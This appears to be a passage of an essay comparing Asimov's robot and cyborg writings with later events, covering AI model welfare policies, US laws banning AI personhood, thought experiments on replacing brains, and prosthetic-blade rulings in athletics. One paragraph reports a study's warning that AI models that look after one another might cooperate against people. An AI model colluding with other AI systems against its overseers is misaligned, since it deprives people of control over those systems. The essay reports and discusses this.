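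The nearest counterpart to the rule on orders, which protects a robot's existence, is a promise Anthropic made about its own conduct. Goa reports that the company will keep the weights of retired models for as long as it exists, and will interview models about their preferences before retiring them. After one such interview in February 2026, Claude Opus 3 got a blog because it had told the company it would like to keep sharing its reflections publicly. Suleyman cites the episode as a case of treating software as if it had feelings. The best defence of the blog and the stored weights is that they cost very little.

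The estimates of machine consciousness in this debate deserve less trust than the easy precautions do. In April 2025 Fish put the chance that Claude or another current model was conscious at roughly 15 per cent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, produced an estimate of 15 to 20 per cent for itself. The agreement does little to confirm either figure, since a model can learn published estimates from its training text and attitudes from its makers.

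Asimov wrote rules for how people should treat robots but none for how robots should treat one another. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models from different companies in seven settings where they dealt with other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress, and to include protections, such as a way to leave, when it designed experiments on other models. Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured behaviour and cannot tell whether concern caused it. They also warn that models that look after one another might cooperate more readily when working against people.

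### American laws on AI personhood

While one company was writing rules to protect its models, several American states were passing laws to prevent AI systems from claiming rights. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022, and four that have enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law, the first, came before ChatGPT and denies legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, to natural features of the environment, inanimate objects and animals as well as to AI.

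Newer bills deal with AI directly. Tennessee's excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood, and a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives contains a similar declaration. Both parties have taken up the subject. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported in September that a Democratic legislator, Adrielle Camuel, was preparing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, one of the dangers Bryson had in mind.

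The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates the problem when it criticises these laws for closing the question permanently. A later legislature can repeal them, though few legislators may care to try. AI Frontiers makes the more precise point that the laws change little today, because AI systems have no rights to lose, and mainly stop judges from recognising any later. Such a law would have ended Andrew's progress early, since he won his freedom in court.

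The supporters of these bills have practical arguments as well as religious ones. A company could copy an AI system many times, and if each copy had a vote, the company could outvote a city. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, however, argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly because a system with something to lose has a reason to obey the law. Their argument is based on the benefits to humans and would hold even if the systems felt nothing.

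Asimov's rules require much less than granting robots personhood. Idaho denies that animals are persons but still punishes cruelty to them, and it could protect robots the same way without changing its personhood law. Declaring AI nonsentient goes further than denying it personhood, because it rejects the most common reason for protecting a machine, that it might be able to suffer. Kant's argument that cruelty to animals makes people crueler to each other could still apply to machines. The legislature in "The Bicentennial Man" also treated protection and personhood separately, and protected robots from harmful orders long before it would call Andrew a man.

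## What Asimov said about cyborgs, and what has happened since

In "Cybernetic Organism", which opens Wu's *Isaac Asimov's Robot City Book 3* (1987), Asimov imagines a human acquiring robotic parts one at a time, then a robot acquiring human ones. He finds that both processes run into problems when they reach the brain. He then guesses how other people would treat the resulting cyborgs. He gives no dates and does not predict that humanity as a whole will merge with its machines.

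That idea does come up in "Segregationist" (1967), a very short story that Asimov reprinted in *The Complete Robot* (1982). Robots, nicknamed Metallos, have become citizens, and a senator needs an artificial heart. His surgeon recommends a fibrous plastic one that responds to the body's own hormones, but the senator insists on titanium. A medical engineer remarks that robots, in turn, now ask him for fibrous parts. He would be happy for the two kinds of intelligence to grow together until nobody could tell them apart. The surgeon calls this "mongrelization" and says he would never change any part of himself. He then sterilises his hands in an oven until they glow red, revealing that he is a robot.

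American opponents of racial mixing used the word "mongrelization," and the story came out the year the Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage. Asimov was writing about prejudice at least as much as about the future of the species.

Asimov returned to the subject in "Intelligent Robots and Cybernetic Organisms", an essay that Author Wars' *Intelligent Robots and Cybernetic Organisms* dates to 1992. It accompanied Roger MacBride Allen's novel *The Modular Man*, in which a dying scientist downloads himself into a machine and his opponents take the machine to court. The reviewer Sauve, in *The Modular Man, Roger MacBride Allen*, liked the essay but thought the novel offered most of the same ideas more entertainingly. In the 1987 essay, Asimov also considers an artificial copy of a person's brain, but he does not say how anyone would make one.

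### Replacing the body

Asimov starts with his own teeth, which are partly metal and partly ceramic. Staples from an operation remain in his breastbone, and his sister-in-law has an artificial hip. Other people have artificial limbs, or pacemakers that work for years, and a few have lived for days or months with artificial hearts. He then imagines replacing every organ except the brain, and concludes that the result would still be a human being.

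The argument is persuasive because no single replacement seems to end a person's humanity. But the same reasoning could justify replacing the brain, so Asimov also needs a reason to stop there. His reason is that the brain holds a person's memories, emotions and learning. American law had recently moved in the same direction. Under a model statute of 1981, a person whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped working is dead, even if a machine keeps the heart beating.

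Emotions also involve the rest of the body. Fear releases adrenaline and makes the heart race, and the neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued that people rely on such bodily signals when they make decisions. Someone with no glands and a pump that ran at one speed would still be human, but might not feel quite like the same person. Asimov had noticed part of this problem twenty years before the essays, in his story about the senator. The titanium heart in the story needs electronics to match its rhythm to the senator's emotional and physical state, and in rare cases those electronics have failed and killed the patient.

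Real artificial hearts are still far less advanced than the senator's. When Asimov wrote his essay, William Schroeder had survived for 620 days on a Jarvik-7, attached to an air compressor and disabled by strokes. In November 2024, surgeons in Sydney gave a man in his forties a BiVACOR, a titanium pump whose only moving part is a rotor suspended by magnets. He went home with it and lived on it for more than a hundred days, until a donor heart became available. Doctors still use artificial hearts mainly to keep patients alive until a transplant. Artificial hips and pacemakers, Asimov's simpler examples, are now routine and permanent.

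Asimov did not discuss putting machinery into a living brain. In a survey of human-machine hybrids, Clarke (2005) judged that techniques for repairing the nervous system in place were in their infancy, but that cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the auditory nerve, were well established. More than a million people have since received cochlear implants. Other patients have electrodes deep in the brain to control the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In 2023, surgeons in California implanted electrodes in Casey Harrell, who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. The electrodes let a computer turn his attempts to speak into words with about 97 per cent accuracy. By early 2026, about twenty people had an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which lets them operate a computer by thinking about movement.

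These devices read signals from the nervous system or stimulate it, but they do not take over any of its thinking. An experiment that Robert Hampson and colleagues published in 2018 came closer to doing that. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the same region with patterns based on each patient's successful attempts, and recall improved by about 35 per cent.

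### Replacing the brain

An artificial kidney does not have to work like a natural one, as long as it cleans the blood. Asimov sets a stricter standard for an artificial brain. It must contain everything the natural brain has learned and copy its exact pattern of working, or the person "is no longer the same human being".

Taken literally, the requirement of an exact replica is too strict, because everyone's brain changes from year to year. A woman who loses a few words after a small stroke is still herself. Asimov could reasonably have accepted a replacement that changed a person no more than ordinary life does.

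Whether the replacement would be conscious at all is a separate question, which the philosopher David Chalmers considered in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, and each chip sends exactly the signals that its neuron would have sent. She behaves as before because her muscles receive the same signals. If her experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have taken her from full consciousness to none, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, at some stage she would see a tomato as washed-out pink while sincerely insisting that it was bright red. Chalmers finds it so implausible that an alert, rational person could be completely wrong about her own mind in this way that he concludes her experience must survive the operation.

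John Searle, who held that consciousness depends on the particular causal powers of the brain, had described a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what she sees. She is going blind and wants to cry out that she sees nothing, but she hears her own voice, no longer under her control, say that there is a red object in front of her. On his view, a chip could copy a neuron's effects on its neighbours and still lack whatever property of neurons produces experience.

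Searle's case is weakest where the patient thinks, in horror, that she is going blind. Her remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so nothing has changed in how her brain works that could give her this new belief. That favours Chalmers, although his argument is plausible rather than proven, and no one has built a chip that matches even one neuron in every respect.

Even a conscious replica might not be the same person as the original. If engineers can build one copy of a woman's brain, they can build two and put them in separate bodies. Each will remember her childhood, but they cannot both be her, since they are two people. Derek Parfit, who made cases like this famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded that strict identity matters less in survival than a continuing chain of memory and character. Asimov's wording does not allow for such doubts, because he considers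 only a replica that replaces the original. Chalmers's gradual operation fits Asimov's view better than a sudden exchange, since there is only one patient at each stage.

### Two kinds of cyborg

Asimov ends up with two "complete" cyborgs: a robotic brain in a human body and a human brain in a robotic body. He expects nearly everyone to accept the first as a human being and to take the second for a robot. He argues that people judge by looks, writing, "You are, after all—at least to most people—what you seem to be." His example is love at first sight, when someone dazzled by a face may take a long time to ask about the character behind it.

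Andrew Martin, a cyborg of the first kind, only partly confirms this. Gangopadhyay points out in *The Cyborg Prophecy* that the robot surgeon whom Andrew asks for a fatal operation refuses because it takes him for a human being. But the legislators know what is in his skull, and his face does not persuade them. Strangers may judge by looks, but looks matter less to people who know somebody's history. Stephen Hawking spoke through a synthesiser that he controlled with his cheek, and nobody took him for a machine, although he still had a human face. Conversation matters too. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine exchanged typed messages with the company's chatbot LaMDA and became convinced that it was sentient, even though it had no body.

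Asimov thinks the only cyborg worth making is a human brain in a robotic body. A robotic brain would be better off in metal, because flesh is fragile. Someone might want to save a fine young body by giving it a robotic brain after its own had died, but the result would be a different individual, and bodies are plentiful. He writes that half a million new ones arrive every day, overstating the number by more than 100,000. Good minds are harder to replace. Some people are still sharp at ninety, while others die at twenty or thirty because their bodies fail. He therefore sees a strong reason to move a healthy brain into a machine, which could give it decades more of useful life.

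This is sound as far as the individual goes, but a body without a working brain is still valuable in a hospital. Its heart, liver and kidneys can save several people, and more than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ. Asimov also considers only what human beings would gain, but Andrew wants a human body because he hopes to live among people as one of them.

### Proving that one is human

Asimov thought any rational court would give a person with a human brain and a robotic body full legal rights. He could vote, and nobody could enslave him. But somebody might still demand proof that the brain was human. The cyborg could most easily prove it by acting in a "human (i.e. nasty)" way to show that the Three Laws of Robotics did not bind him. He could knock the challenger down and break his jaw, which no robot could do.

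Asimov mentions that he had used this test in his story "Evidence", which appeared in 1946, a year earlier than he remembered, and is part of his *I, Robot* (1950). Stephen Byerley is running for mayor, and a political fixer named Francis Quinn spreads the rumour that he is a robot, because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Quinn's agent secretly tries to X-ray him, but Byerley carries a shield and defends his right to privacy. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist from "Liar!", explains that good behaviour can't settle the question either, because the Three Laws resemble the principles of a decent person. A candidate who never hurts anyone may be a robot or a very good man.

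At a rally, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley does, and wins the election. Calvin later points out that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was also a robot. The punch is therefore good evidence that Byerley is human only if someone has already established that the heckler is human. If the heckler tried to prove that by punching somebody else, the same problem would arise with that person. Byerley has his body atomised when he dies, so nobody ever finds out whether he was a robot.

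By 1987 the Zeroth Law had given the test a second flaw within Asimov's fiction. A robot that put humanity above any individual might break a person's jaw if it believed that doing so would help elect the right mayor for humanity. Outside the fiction, the test proves nothing, because real robots have no First Law. In 2015, for example, an industrial robot killed a technician at a Volkswagen plant in Germany.

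Asimov's own, more practical objection is that a cyborg who keeps hitting people will not make many friends. The cyborg might also ask why he has to prove anything when his challenger does not.

### Blades and the 400 metres

Asimov expects that even a cyborg with full rights would live under some special regulations. His metal fists might count as lethal weapons, and the law might forbid him to strike a human being even in self-defence. Asimov has just recommended striking a human being as proof of humanity, and this rule would make that a crime. The rule would also be harsher than necessary, since the ordinary law of self-defence already limits people to proportionate force, whatever they hit with.

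He adds that a cyborg couldn't compete on equal terms in various sports. Later events have come closer to testing this prediction than his others. Oscar Pistorius, a South African sprinter whose legs end below the knee, ran on curved carbon-fibre blades. Athletics' governing body, the IAAF (now World Athletics), had scientists in Cologne study his movement, oxygen intake and blood lactate in a simulated 400-metre race. As McArdle (2016) recounts, the IAAF concluded that he used less mechanical effort than other runners and that the blade had a mechanical advantage of more than 30 per cent over a healthy ankle. It banned him in January 2008.

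The Court of Arbitration for Sport lifted the ban that May because the IAAF had not shown that the blades gave Pistorius a net advantage over the whole race. The Cologne tests had concentrated on running in a straight line at speed and left out the start, where blades are a handicap. Experts in Houston had found no net advantage, but they had measured different things from the Cologne tests. The ruling applied only to Pistorius and his model of blade. He reached the 400-metre semi-finals at the 2012 Olympics.

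By the time the American Blake Leeper wanted to do the same, the rules had put the burden of proof on the athlete. He had run 400 metres in 44.42 seconds in 2018, almost half a second faster than the qualifying standard for the Tokyo Olympics. The IAAF disallowed his times because he had not shown that his blades gave him no overall advantage. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2020), Leeper asked which tests he had to pass and what results would count. More than eight months later, the IAAF told him that there were no required tests or benchmarks and he could submit whatever evidence he thought appropriate. His scientists tested his starts, top speed, bend running, oxygen use and endurance, and the IAAF still refused.

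In October 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled partly in Leeper's favor. His lawyers, Winston & Strawn (2020), announced that it had struck down the burden of proof placed on him as unlawful and discriminatory. World Athletics now had to prove that he had an advantage, and the court decided that it had. According to the court's summary, his blades made him several inches taller than he could have been on biological legs. His lawyers called this racially discriminatory because Leeper is Black and the formula for estimating a runner's natural height came from measurements that included no Black people.

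Leeper tried again with blades that reduced his standing height from 189.2 to 184 centimetres. A panel at World Athletics (2021) rejected those too, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the panel's decision.

Unlike a robotic body, a running blade has no motor, power supply or connection to the nerves, and it can return only energy that the runner has put into it. Thirteen years of litigation over these passive springs have left experts divided, but a powered metal body would at least be an easier case. Asimov was right that sport would treat such people differently, but he was thinking of strength, whereas Leeper lost his case because of the height his blades gave him.

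Asimov's last prediction is that cyborgs will face prejudice, even if their bodies of ceramic, plastic and fibre look and feel human. People already hate one another over skin colour, religion or an accent, so he concludes, "Cyborgs will have their difficulties, no matter what." This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people go by appearances, because people would first have to find out that a human-looking cyborg with a human brain is different. Events since then give his prediction mixed support. Clarke found that society had readily accepted the early medical cyborgs, and nobody shuns a neighbour for having a pacemaker. Rivals and officials did complain about Pistorius, who had many admirers, but only when he became fast enough to threaten other runners.

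### Restoring and enhancing

*Human enhancement* is the use of technology to give people abilities beyond normal health, rather than to restore lost ones. The rule in Leeper's case depends on that distinction. The Sports Integrity Initiative reported that the judges accepted the rule's purpose as allowing aids that compensate for a disability and excluding aids that do more. To apply it, they had to compare Leeper with himself as he would be with biological legs. Nobody could measure those legs, so the dispute depended on a formula for estimating their length.

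Medicine has the same difficulty, with less precise numbers. An artificial heart that lets a woman of eighty climb stairs as she did at fifty restores an ability she once had, but also gives her one that is unusual at her age. The philosopher John Harris, in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), argues that the distinction between restoring abilities and enhancing them has no moral importance. Vaccines give healthy people a resistance to disease they would not otherwise have, and few people object to them on that ground. Michael Sandel objects to enhancement in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) because he sees danger in the wish to master everything about ourselves, including talents he thinks we ought to regard as gifts. His objection would apply even if enhancement were safe and free for everyone.

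The athletics cases give little help with Sandel's worry, but they show where fairness matters. In a race, whatever one runner gains from a device, the others lose, but nobody would be worse off if Leeper walked to the shops on his tallest blades. Many valuable abilities, such as seeing well or remembering names, usually benefit one person without harming others, though they can also decide who gets a job. Clarke expected the rich and the armed forces to acquire the first serious enhancements, which is a stronger reason to widen access or regulate particular contests than to forbid enhancement altogether.

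Putting a human brain in a robotic body, as Asimov imagined, would be both treatment and enhancement. It would rescue someone from a dying body and also give him metal fists and extra decades of life. Sports officials can handle such a mixture by ruling on the equipment, as they did when they considered Leeper's second pair of blades separately from his first. Asimov's cyborg could not change his body before a race, so a rule about equipment would also decide whether he could compete.
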